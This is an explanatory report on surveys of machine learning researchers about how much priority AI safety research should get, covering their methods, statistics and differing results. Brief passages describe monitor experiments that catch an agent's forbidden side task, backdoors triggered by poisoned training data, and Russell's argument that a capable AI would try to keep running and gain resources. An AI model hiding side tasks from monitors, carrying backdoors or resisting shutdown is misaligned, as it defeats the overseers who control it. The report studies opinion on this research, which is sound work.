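# What machine learning researchers think of AI safety research, and what decides whether they take it up

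## What the surveys ask and whom they ask

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at a task by fitting themselves to data. Nearly every current AI system, including chatbots, depends on it. AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of such systems rather than to make them more capable. Since 2016, several research groups have asked researchers who publish machine learning papers, among other things, how much priority safety research should get. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Understanding the answers requires knowing who these researchers are, how they earn their standing, and what the question writers meant by safety.

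### The authors

Survey designers find their respondents through publications. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports on the 2023 ESPAI, which recruited people who had published in the previous year at one of six top venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The 2016 and 2022 rounds used only NeurIPS and ICML, as did a separate 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021). That paper acknowledges that its method may underweight industry researchers who build products and seldom publish.

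Many of the people on such lists are still in training. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, sent a questionnaire about reviewing to everyone involved in ICLR 2025. Of the 2,385 who completed it, about 40% were doctoral students, 25% professors and 20% people in industry. These were volunteers, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the field. Academics also do much of the writing on papers produced with companies. According to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about 80% of these joint papers have a first author from a university, and in this field the first author usually writes the paper. AI World examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that Chinese and US institutions accounted for a substantial share of the authorships.

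The population has also grown greatly. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of the leading AI conferences, counts 407 NeurIPS papers in 2015 and 4,036 in 2024. *NeurIPS 2026*, an overview by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports 9,112 accepted items for that year, though the total includes several tracks besides the main one.

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether growth in papers comes from more authors or from more papers per author. It divides each paper equally among its authors, so the number of papers in a year equals the number of authors multiplied by their average output, and any growth in papers splits exactly into growth in authors and growth in output. For submissions to ICLR between its 2017 and 2025 editions, growth in authors accounts for 101.4% of the total, a share above 100% because average output fell slightly.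 The study also found heavy turnover among computer scientists who post preprints, with newcomers and returning authors replacing people who had stopped. A survey repeated after seven years therefore reaches a largely different set of people, and its average answer can change without anyone having changed their mind.

### Why a conference paper matters so much

Computing has long treated conference papers as finished publications, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. Computing conferences review full-length papers, and an accepted paper usually needs no journal version. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, told tenure committees in 1999 that the field prefers conference publication, in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. *Unique Considerations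 for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the CRA's current advice, which is that competitive conferences rank equal to journals or above them. Departments act on this. Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, describe conferences as the typical premier venue, and the department encloses the CRA document with each candidate's file to help colleagues from other disciplines interpret the publication list.

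NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, just under a quarter. A hiring or promotion committee that cannot judge a candidate's work directly can treat acceptance at such a selective venue as a sign of its quality. In *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025), Amato and colleagues call this indirect method useful but not definitive, since a paper can be weaker or stronger than the venue it appears in. They also worry that evaluators with too many papers to read have started counting them instead.

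Researchers are under real pressure to publish. In *Position*, a paper on the strains of the conference system, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the number of AI papers per faculty member doubled within a decade, to more than 4.5 a year. Li and colleagues found flat output, but they divide papers among everyone whose name appears, including students, whereas Chen and colleagues divide them among professors alone. Both findings can be right if each professor now has more junior co-authors. Chen and colleagues think the strain falls especially on doctoral students, who need papers at these conferences to get a job.

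Of the people who answered Rao and colleagues' survey, 79% had recently been both authors and reviewers at top conferences. The people who receive questionnaires about safety are therefore largely the same people who decide whether safety papers are accepted. They enforce the field's professional norms, meaning shared expectations about what counts as good research, and so help to settle whether a topic has legitimacy, meaning that a serious person can work on it without losing reputation. Their survey answers about safety may differ from how they score safety papers in review.

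### What counts as safety research

The ESPAI questionnaire defines AI safety research as any AI-related research whose primary aim is to minimise the potential risks of AI systems, beyond any reduction in risk that comes from making them more capable. Research therefore qualifies by its purpose. The 2016 questionnaire, whose examples Zhang and colleagues reproduce, included work on making algorithms interpretable to humans, but only if the aim was safety rather than performance. Its other examples were formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as applied to AI, policy research on how to spread AI's benefits, and research on long-term existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future.

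Defining safety research by its purpose is awkward in practice. The journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) selected for presentation at this December's conference include one by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues on "circuits", the small groups of components inside a network that jointly carry out some operation. Under the ESPAI wording, whether this paper is safety research depends on why the researchers wanted to understand circuits, and two people could do identical experiments for different reasons.

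After consulting safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues replaced the ESPAI's definition for their 2019 survey with one that covers work on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. This definition classifies research by its result, so someone who keeps an image classifier working in fog is doing safety research even if they only wanted a better classifier. Under the ESPAI's definition, that work might not count. A fair number of mainstream researchers, meaning people who publish at general machine learning venues and do not work mainly on safety, could therefore regard themselves as already doing some safety research under the 2019 definition.

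O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) drew the field's boundary differently in *Expert Survey*. They mapped 105 technical research areas in 20 categories under the name "reliability and security" and deliberately left out policy research, which the ESPAI examples had included. They judged an area's importance by whether progress in it would reduce the risk of harms causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They mainly invited people who had written key papers in these areas, so the survey describes opinion within the specialty, not in machine learning at large.

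One area on that list is the oversight of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other software. In a typical experiment, researchers give an agent an ordinary job and a forbidden side task, have a second model read the record of its actions, and count how often this monitor detects the side task. Another area is testing for dangerous capabilities. Before a model is released, evaluators try to find out whether it could give real help to somebody building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A third area, backdoors, is closer to conventional computer security, and researchers can work on it without holding any opinion about human extinction. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data may plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Miao Lin and colleagues,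 also on the 2026 NeurIPS list, offer a method with mathematical guarantees for detecting the poisoned examples, designed for data in which some categories are much rarer than others.

Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. ESPAI respondents read a description of the problem by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who wrote that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system trained to maximise the time people spend watching videos may learn that outrage keeps them watching. The system has done what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong goal. Scalable oversight, a branch of alignment research, deals with the harder case in which people can no longer check a system's work unaided. One proposal is to have a person answer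 difficult questions with the help of several copies of a model, train a new model to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process.

### The subject's standing before 2016

Little of this appeared at the main conferences in the mid-2010s. In 2014 Russell published the argument just quoted in an online discussion for general readers, and the best-known treatment of the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014), was a book by a philosopher, Nick Bostrom. Many machine learning researchers thought the topic premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He was joking, but the remark fairly accurately expressed a professional judgement that engineers could not yet do anything about the worry, whatever its merits.

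*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, described the dangers as failures that researchers could study with ordinary machine learning methods. Its examples included a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, and one that finds a way to collect its reward without cleaning. The first ESPAI went out the same year, to people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015. In their 2019 survey of published machine learning researchers, Zhang and colleagues still let respondents answer that they were hearing of AI safety for the first time. Both surveys came well before Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent figures publicly endorsed concerns about existential risk in 2023.

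### Four attitudes and one researcher

A researcher may think that AI is risky, that safety is an important problem, that society should give it more priority, or that they should work on it themselves. None of these views implies another, though they are easy to confuse.

Marta, an invented example, is in the fourth year of a doctorate on making image generators run faster. She puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at one in ten, considers alignment a very important problem, and would gladly see public spending on it doubled. But she does not intend to work on it. All three of her papers are about image generation, her adviser knows nothing about alignment, she will be looking for a job next autumn, and she supposes that other people would be better at alignment work. The table shows how she would answer the surveys.

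| What the question is about | How the survey puts it | Marta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Grace and colleagues: the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Importance | Grace and colleagues: whether Russell's argument points at an important problem | "Very important problem" |
| Society's priority | Grace and colleagues: how much society should prioritise safety research, relative to now | "Much more" |
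| Value of the work | Grace and colleagues: how valuable it is to work on Russell's problem today, compared with other problems in AI | "More valuable" |
| Familiarity | Zhang and colleagues: a scale from never having heard of AI safety to having worked on it | Somewhere in the middle |
| Her own plans | No question | No record |

Nobody could tell Marta from a full-time safety researcher by the first four rows alone. The question about the value of the work comes closest to covering her own plans, but it is about value in general, and she may think the work is well worth doing, but by somebody else. The familiarity scale does separate her from the safety researcher, but only by what each has done in the past.

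Respondents to the priority question say whether society should prioritize safety research more or less than it does now, without having to consider what would be given up. Somebody who thinks the risk is tiny may still answer "more" if they believe hardly anyone is working on it, and "about the same" may come from somebody very worried who believes the companies already have large teams. Because the question is about society, Marta can answer it without imagining the money coming out of her own department's budget. Conversely, a student who joins a laboratory with a safety grant may work on alignment for years while doubting that the risk is large.

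Surveys can ask about personal conduct. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents who opposed colleagues' work on a military use of AI, such as autonomous weapons, what they would do if their own organisation took it up, with answers that ranged from avoiding the project to resigning. A similar survey on safety might ask Marta what share of the coming year she means to spend on safety research, or whether she would accept a safety post at her present salary. Her answers would still describe only what she intends, and one would have to look at her papers to learn what she does with her time.

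## Repeated surveys on how much priority safety research should get

In 2016, 49% of the machine learning authors who answered ESPAI's priority question wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had. The share was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. These figures come from the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace and colleagues. Some figures in earlier write-ups differ by a percentage point, probably because the team kept revising its code and data cleaning. Grace and colleagues mention in their preprint that such revisions had moved one of their older forecasts by a year.

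### How AI Impacts ran the survey

The first wave drew replies from 352 of 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015, according to the 2018 paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted a randomly chosen half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, because the other half had gone to a different survey. Of those contacted, 738 people (17%) took part. For the October 2023 wave, the team collected about 21,800 names from six venues and found addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. In that wave, 2,778 people (15%) took part.

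Grace and colleagues tested whether payment would raise the response rate to their 2023 survey. They offered $50, or the same sum to a charity, to a random 5% of the people on their list, and nothing to another random 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered the money to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, so the payment came to about $190 an hour. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions about risk would not affect whether they took part. The one in seven who replied may still differ in opinion from the rest, which would introduce non-response bias.

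Nobody answered every question, because the questionnaire has too many for a quarter of an hour. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that most questions go to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. This is why the priority question has 1,329 answers in 2023 although 2,778 people took part. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, though some critics took the smaller numbers as a sign that respondents had skipped questions they disliked. Since the 1,329 were picked at random, they differ from the other participants only by chance. Asking fewer people does increase the sampling error, which was fairly large in 2016, when just 167 people received and answered the priority question.

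| Survey | Authors invited | Took part | Answered the priority question | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 167 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 524 | At most 524 | 68%, under another definition |
| ESPAI 2022 | Half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 | 263 | 68% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 | 1,329 | 70% |
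| ESPAI 2024 | Tens of thousands of people | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The change from two venues to six in 2023 could have affected comparisons with earlier surveys, since AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics than NeurIPS and ICML. To check this, Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of their 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample, and found very similar opinions. But the detailed comparison they print covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones and omits the priority question, so it is only indirect evidence that the change did not affect answers about how much priority safety research should get.

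AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. At the end of October 2025 its FAQ still listed the results as coming soon, and AI Impacts does not appear to have released them since or run a later wave. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey of AI researchers this November, but its headline result, that more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, is about the pace of AI, not the priority of safety research. The most recent ESPAI figure on priority is therefore three years old.

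### What people answered

Respondents first read ESPAI's definition of safety research and some examples. They were then asked, "How much should society prioritize AI safety research ..." They could choose "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" or "much more". Because respondents were comparing with the priority safety research had at the time, the baseline in 2023 was different from the one in 2016.

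In 2016 the most common answer was "about the same". The 2018 paper gives the full distribution: 5% said "much less", 6% "less", 41% "about the same", 35% "more" and 12% "much more". (The last two add up to slightly less than the journal's 49% because of rounding and later revisions.) Only 11% wanted society to do less. Most respondents who did not favour more safety research were content with the current level, or perhaps had no view and picked the middle.

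The journal article shows the spread of answers for 2022 and 2023 only as a chart, without numbers, but some of the shares can be estimated. In 2023, 30% of respondents chose one of the three lower answers, a smaller share than had chosen "about the same" alone in 2016. The other 70% chose one of the top two answers. The chart's scale ends at 40%, so neither of those can have drawn much more than that, and "much more" must have drawn at least roughly a quarter of respondents, about twice its share in 2016. So both the strongest answer and the milder one became more common.

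The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose by 19 percentage points from 2016 to 2022. Only 11% wanted less in 2016, so even if all of them had switched to "more", the other 8 points would have had to come from the middle answers. These figures can't show how individuals changed their minds, because the 2022 survey reached mostly different people.

In 2023 AI Impacts also tested whether the answers depended on the examples. Half of the respondents saw the four examples used in earlier waves, and the other half also saw a fifth, on finding and reducing bias in AI models so that their decisions are fair. Grace and colleagues found practically no difference between the two groups, though the longer list might well have drawn more support from researchers who care about discrimination in hiring software and think extinction far-fetched. With the five answers scored from 1 to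 5, the groups' averages differed by 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers scatter). A gap at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time.

With 1,329 respondents, the margin of error on that comparison is about 0.11 standard deviations either way, so the extra example can have had at most a small effect. But this was a weak test, because both halves of the sample read the same general definition and saw existential risk on the list. Nobody has published results for a list without existential risk.

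### How much of the rise could be chance

The share of authors who favour more priority in a random sample will usually differ from the share among all authors. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a share *p* among *N* respondents, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For the 167 respondents in 2016, this gives √(0.49 × 0.51/167), or 3.9 percentage points. The same formula gives 2.9 points for 2022 and 1.3 points for 2023. The 2023 figure is much smaller because five times as many people answered as in 2022.

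The standard error of the difference between two waves is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. From 2016 to 2022 the share rose by 19 points, 3.9 times the standard error of 4.8 points. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. From 2022 to 2023 the share rose by 2 points, about 0.6 of the standard error of 3.1 points, which is a normal difference between two samples of the same population.

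| Comparison | Change | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors | 95% range for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | +19 points | 4.8 points | 3.9 | +10 to +28 points |
| 2022 to 2023 | +2 points | 3.1 points | 0.6 | −4 to +8 points |

Sampling error alone doesn't explain the first rise, but the size of that rise is uncertain and could be anywhere from ten points to nearly thirty. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI risk, opinion could have stayed the same or risen by five or six points. The figures do rule out a second rise on the scale of the first.

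All of this assumes that the people who answered are a random sample of the people AI Impacts set out to study. The formula accounts only for random sampling error. If people who reply differ from those who don't, a larger sample will not remove the resulting bias.

### The survey of 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in 2019, midway between the first two ESPAI waves in 2016 and 2022. They drew on the same two conferences as ESPAI, and Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. Of those who answered, 68% thought AI safety should have more priority than it had at the time, which matches the ESPAI figure for 2022.

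Zhang and colleagues define safety research by its result, while ESPAI defines it by its purpose. If the two surveys are read as a single series, the whole increase happened between 2016 and 2019, and opinion then stayed level for four years, even as language models went from a curiosity to a consumer product. That would be striking, but it depends on treating the two definitions as equivalent.

It is unclear whether this difference raised or lowered the 2019 figure. Few engineers object to robust and trustworthy systems, so the 2019 wording may have won support from people whom ESPAI's mention of long-term existential risk would have put off. But many researchers were already working on robustness in 2019, and respondents who counted that work as safety research had less reason to ask for more. If the 2019 wording did raise the figure, support as measured by ESPAI's question may have risen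 gradually up to 2022. The two results are less alike than the matching 68% suggests, but in both surveys a clear majority of authors at these conferences already favoured more safety research before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Zhang and colleagues also asked about familiarity with AI safety, which affects how to interpret answers about priority. People who have worked on the subject have some idea of what researchers are doing and what they lack, while people new to the term can only judge the definition in the survey. ESPAI has no equivalent question about safety research, but its 2023 edition included one on how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", for which the questionnaire gave the example of having a particular interest in the subject. Most of the 70% who wanted more safety research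 must therefore be people with other interests, which makes the figure more useful as a measure of mainstream opinion but less so as a guide to what well-informed people think safety research needs.

### Russell's problem

The priority question covers everything from formal verification to policy. A separate set of ESPAI questions covers only alignment, as Stuart Russell describes it.

Russell's argument requires only a system that is very good at choosing actions that achieve its objective. The system need not be conscious or hostile. Nobody knows how to write down everything people value, so the objective will leave things out. In optimization, a system whose objective depends on only *k* of its *n* variables will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if someone asks a planning program to divide 100 hectares between wheat and woodland to maximize the harvest, the best plan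 is all wheat, because woodland is not in the objective and every hectare of it reduces the harvest. The program has made no mistake, and a more capable one would find the same plan faster. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system would also try to keep running and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

Grace and colleagues asked how important this problem is, and whether it is harder or more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In 2023, 54% of respondents called it at least very important, including 13% who placed it among the most important problems in the field. 57% called it harder than other problems, including 21% who called it much harder. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. The 2022 answers had the same pattern.

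Respondents in the later waves rated the problem as more important, more urgent and more difficult than respondents in 2016 did. According to the 2018 paper, 39% of respondents in the first wave called the problem very important or among the field's most important, and 33% called it harder or much harder than other problems. Asked about working on it at that time, 63% said this was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other problems, 28% said it was about as valuable, and only 8% said it was more valuable.

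This result is arguably the best indication in the series of whether mainstream researchers will take up safety work. People choose research topics by comparing them with other topics, and support for safety research is weakest when respondents make that comparison, as they do in the value question.

### Why an important problem might not be worth working on today

Some of the gap comes from the wording. A person can call any number of problems very important, but the value question requires a comparison, and most problems in a field cannot be more valuable to work on than the rest. On the importance scale, only the top answer, "among the most important problems in the field", requires such a comparison, and 13% chose it in 2023. The gap is therefore smaller than the 54% figure suggests. Wording cannot explain the 2016 answers, though. Someone who thinks Russell's problem is one important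 problem among many should rate work on it as about as valuable as work on other problems, but 63% rated it less valuable.

Difficulty could explain why a respondent might call Russell's problem very important and much harder than other problems, but a poor use of time. The value of a year's research depends on both what a solution would be worth and the chance that the year brings one closer. Suppose a year spent making image generators faster has an even chance of producing something useful, and a year on Russell's problem has one chance in a hundred. Success on Russell's problem would then need to be worth fifty times as much for the two years to be equally valuable.

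The trend does not fit very well with the explanation that difficulty puts people off. Between 2016 and 2023, the share who called the problem harder than others rose from 33% to 57%, yet the rated value of working on it also rose. Growth in perceived importance may have outweighed the growth in perceived difficulty, but then difficulty is not the main factor in how people rate the work.

Timing may matter more, since the question contains the word "today" and the argument is about highly advanced AI. In 2016, the combined forecast of ESPAI respondents was a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. A researcher who believed this could reasonably leave the problem to later researchers, who would know what the machines looked like. Andrew Ng made the same point when he joked about overpopulation on Mars.

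However, respondents' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive do not track their answers about value. By 2022 the even-odds year had moved only from 2061 to 2060, although respondents now saw the problem as more urgent. The next year it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but the pattern of answers to the Russell questions did not change. Before 2022, researchers may have changed their minds about whether work on present systems will still apply to advanced ones. In 2016 nobody knew what kind of program a very capable AI would be. By 2022 large language models were a plausible candidate, and a researcher could run alignment experiments on one without first deciding when human-level AI would arrive. This is speculation, since ESPAI has no question about it, but it would explain why urgency rose while the forecast date hardly moved.

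Other respondents may have been thinking of themselves. Economists say that a person has a comparative advantage in the work where they give up least by doing it, and for Marta, the invented doctoral student, that work is probably image generation. The value question does not specify who would do the work, so she might answer "more valuable" for the field as a whole or "less valuable" for herself. If most respondents answered for themselves, many could have given low ratings and still wanted a larger alignment field. This reading would reconcile the value answers with the 70% who want society to give safety more priority, but it requires many people to have taken an impersonally worded question personally. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each one means, and a record of such sessions for this question would be very useful.

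A less flattering possibility is that respondents are being polite. They give up nothing by agreeing that a problem is important or that society should do more about it. Comparing it with other problems in AI is slightly harder, because their own subject is among them, and politeness is no longer enough to make them favor safety. Surveys on good causes often get polite agreement, so it would be odd if ESPAI got none.

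Politeness may add some points to the 54% and the 70%, but it is unlikely to have produced either majority, because many of these respondents were willing to dismiss concerns about AI in other answers. In 2016, 30% of them said that Russell's argument described no real problem or an unimportant one. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

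The priority question and the Russell questions also concern different things. A researcher who wants more work on interpretability, or more policy research on how to spread AI's benefits, can answer "much more" to the priority question and still think alignment is a distraction. The 70% therefore doesn't measure support for alignment research in particular.

Of these explanations, wording and comparative advantage seem the most likely for 2023. Timing seems to have mattered more in 2016, when so many people rated the work below other problems. The published totals cannot show which explanation is right, but AI Impacts has put the anonymised 2023 answers online. Because the same people answered all three Russell questions, anyone could check whether those who called the problem much harder also thought the work less valuable. AI Impacts already gives different wordings of some questions to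 randomly chosen groups, and a future survey could do the same here. Leaving out "today" for one group would measure the effect of timing, and asking another group how valuable the work would be for them personally would show how many people had read the original question that way.

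## Surveys that ask researchers about their worries and the pace of AI

ESPAI respondents pick from answers that AI Impacts wrote in advance. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of those who answered mentioned existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) call this a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term, speculative risks. The result seems at first to conflict with ESPAI, in which 70% of respondents had said less than a year earlier that they wanted society to give safety research more priority.

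### How the UCL team collected and sorted the answers

The team collected 43,325 articles posted to the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or computational linguistics, and wrote to a random sample of 99,516 of their 165,226 authors. Social scientists who study AI and people who use AI tools in other sciences also post under these headings, so the sample covers a wider range of researchers than the 2023 ESPAI, which recruited from six top venues.

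The survey was open for a month and offered no payment. In that time, 7,595 people began it and 5,318 finished. The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began, but only 5.3% of those invited finished. After dropping people who had not confirmed their consent, the team analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, 71% had a doctorate and 81% were men. Among those who named a country, a quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The Chinese share looks low for this field, and the questionnaire was only in English.

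In all, 3,718 people filled in the box about their worries. To turn their answers into percentages, the team first tried software that groups similar texts, but found the results unhelpful and switched to reading and labelling each answer by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 labels. The team discussed and merged these, then labelled all the answers using a final list of 51, including one for answers that did not address the question and one for answers that fitted nowhere else.

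An answer could receive up to three labels. For example, an answer about fake videos swinging elections and translators losing their jobs would count under both misinformation and jobs. The published shares therefore add up to about 137%, or roughly 1.4 labels per answer, although respondents were asked for one thing.

Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She thinks the team's knowledge of current debates helped them notice distinctions that software would have missed. That is plausible, but O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often a second reader, working alone, would have chosen the same labels.

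### What worried researchers most

No single worry dominated. The table gives the most common labels and those that bear on safety research or the pace of AI.

| Label | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
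| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
| Performance | 4.0% | Invented facts and other limits in accuracy and robustness |
| Black box | 3.8% | Models whose reasoning nobody can inspect |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
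| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | General fears that AI is unsafe |
| Speed | 1.6% | Rapid development of ever larger models |
| Training data | 1.1% | How companies obtain and credit the data |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% | Progress stalling or pausing |

Existential risk comes sixteenth on the full list. With 3,718 answers, the standard error on a share of 3.4% is only 0.3 percentage points, so chance has little effect. The choice of labels matters more. ESPAI's question about existential risk treats extinction and similarly permanent disempowerment as a single outcome, but the UCL team gave disempowerment its own label and used it for one respondent's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. The team put under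 unspecified safety another respondent's answer that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at any intellectual task, was approaching before anybody was ready for it in terms of safety.

The labels for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety and disempowerment add up to 12.0%. The share of people who named at least one of these worries must be somewhat lower, because some answers will have had two of the labels, but it is probably well above 3.4%, since most answers had only one label. A reasonable guess is that about a tenth of people worried about AI systems escaping human control or displacing human choice, though some of them may have meant something milder, such as work losing its meaning.

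Even the larger figure is small compared with the nearly one quarter of answers that raised worries about malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Karanam observes that few of these respondents described a particular use, which makes the boundaries between the labels uncertain. The team's example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which most readers would take to mean malicious use. The answer could refer to a student using AI to write an essay or to somebody making a biological weapon.

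The shares also depend on who replied. Bias was named by 8% of women and 4% of men, so a sample with equal numbers of each would have put it at about 6% instead of 4.5%. O'Donovan and colleagues compared groups by sex, by employer and by three attitudes, including whether respondents thought AGI inevitable. They compared each difference with its standard error and called it significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Fifty labels and five ways of dividing the sample allow about 250 comparisons, and about a dozen would be significant by chance even if the groups did not differ. The team ran only some of them, but small gaps still deserve little weight, such as the one on jobs, which 9% of company researchers and 7% of others named. The gap on hype, 7% in companies against 4% elsewhere, is much less likely to be luck, because chance would produce one that large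 only about once in 50,000 tries. According to Karanam, the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

### How 3% and 70% can both be right

Marta, the invented doctoral student, takes the risk of extinction seriously and wants much more safety research. If the UCL team had asked for her single greatest worry, she might well have named fake photographs in election campaigns, because she works on image generators and sees her field making convincing fakes easier to make. The team would have classified her answer as misinformation, so she would not have counted towards the 3.4%, even though the same opinions put her among the 70% in ESPAI.

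A question about researchers' single greatest worry doesn't measure how many of them share a given worry, because it leaves out the worries they rank lower. If every researcher took the same twenty dangers equally seriously and named one at random, each danger would appear in about 5% of the answers, even though everyone worried about all twenty.

Other answers from the UCL respondents also show that a large majority can support action on an issue that very few name as their greatest worry. Only 1.1% named training data, but when O'Donovan and colleagues asked what AI companies should be allowed to train their models on, more than 65% wanted companies either to get explicit permission from creators or to let them opt out. Only 3.0% named irresponsibility by developers or users, but two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects.

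The priority question also covers much more than existential risk. Under ESPAI's definition, safety research includes a method for detecting fake videos, if its inventors wanted to limit the harm from such videos, and a test of whether a chatbot would help a criminal. Someone who worries most about malicious use therefore has good reason to answer "more". Someone who worries most about models that nobody can inspect does too, because the examples that ESPAI respondents read included interpretability. People who mainly fear unemployment or the power of a few companies have less reason to answer "more", since those are largely problems for governments, though the examples did include some policy research.

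The UCL results suggest that much of the support behind the 70% figure probably comes from people concerned with misuse, deception and unreliable systems. If most supporters of safety research had been thinking mainly of extinction, more than one researcher in thirty should have named it when free to name any concern. Some people with these other concerns reject the worry about extinction outright. One respondent, quoted at length under malicious use, says they do not fear a rogue superintelligent machine, but do fear what people will do with much stupider ones.

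O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their question supports this conclusion less well, because respondents were saying what worried them, and a person may expect superintelligence without being much troubled by it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have meant something modest or very distant. Still, a group in which half think AGI is inevitable does not obviously see AI as just another technology.

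Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as a worry, but few in either group did (5% and 1%). Those who thought AGI was inevitable were less likely to name hype (2%, compared with 10%).

### Researchers who see both high risks and high benefits

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) also surveyed people who publish on AI, but asked them to rate risks and benefits separately. They contacted AI scientists through the Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings, and 2,352 replied, about 8% of those contacted. They then grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers, deriving the groups from the data instead of fixing cut-off points beforehand. O'Donovan and colleagues report the result alongside that of a parallel survey of the public.

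| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

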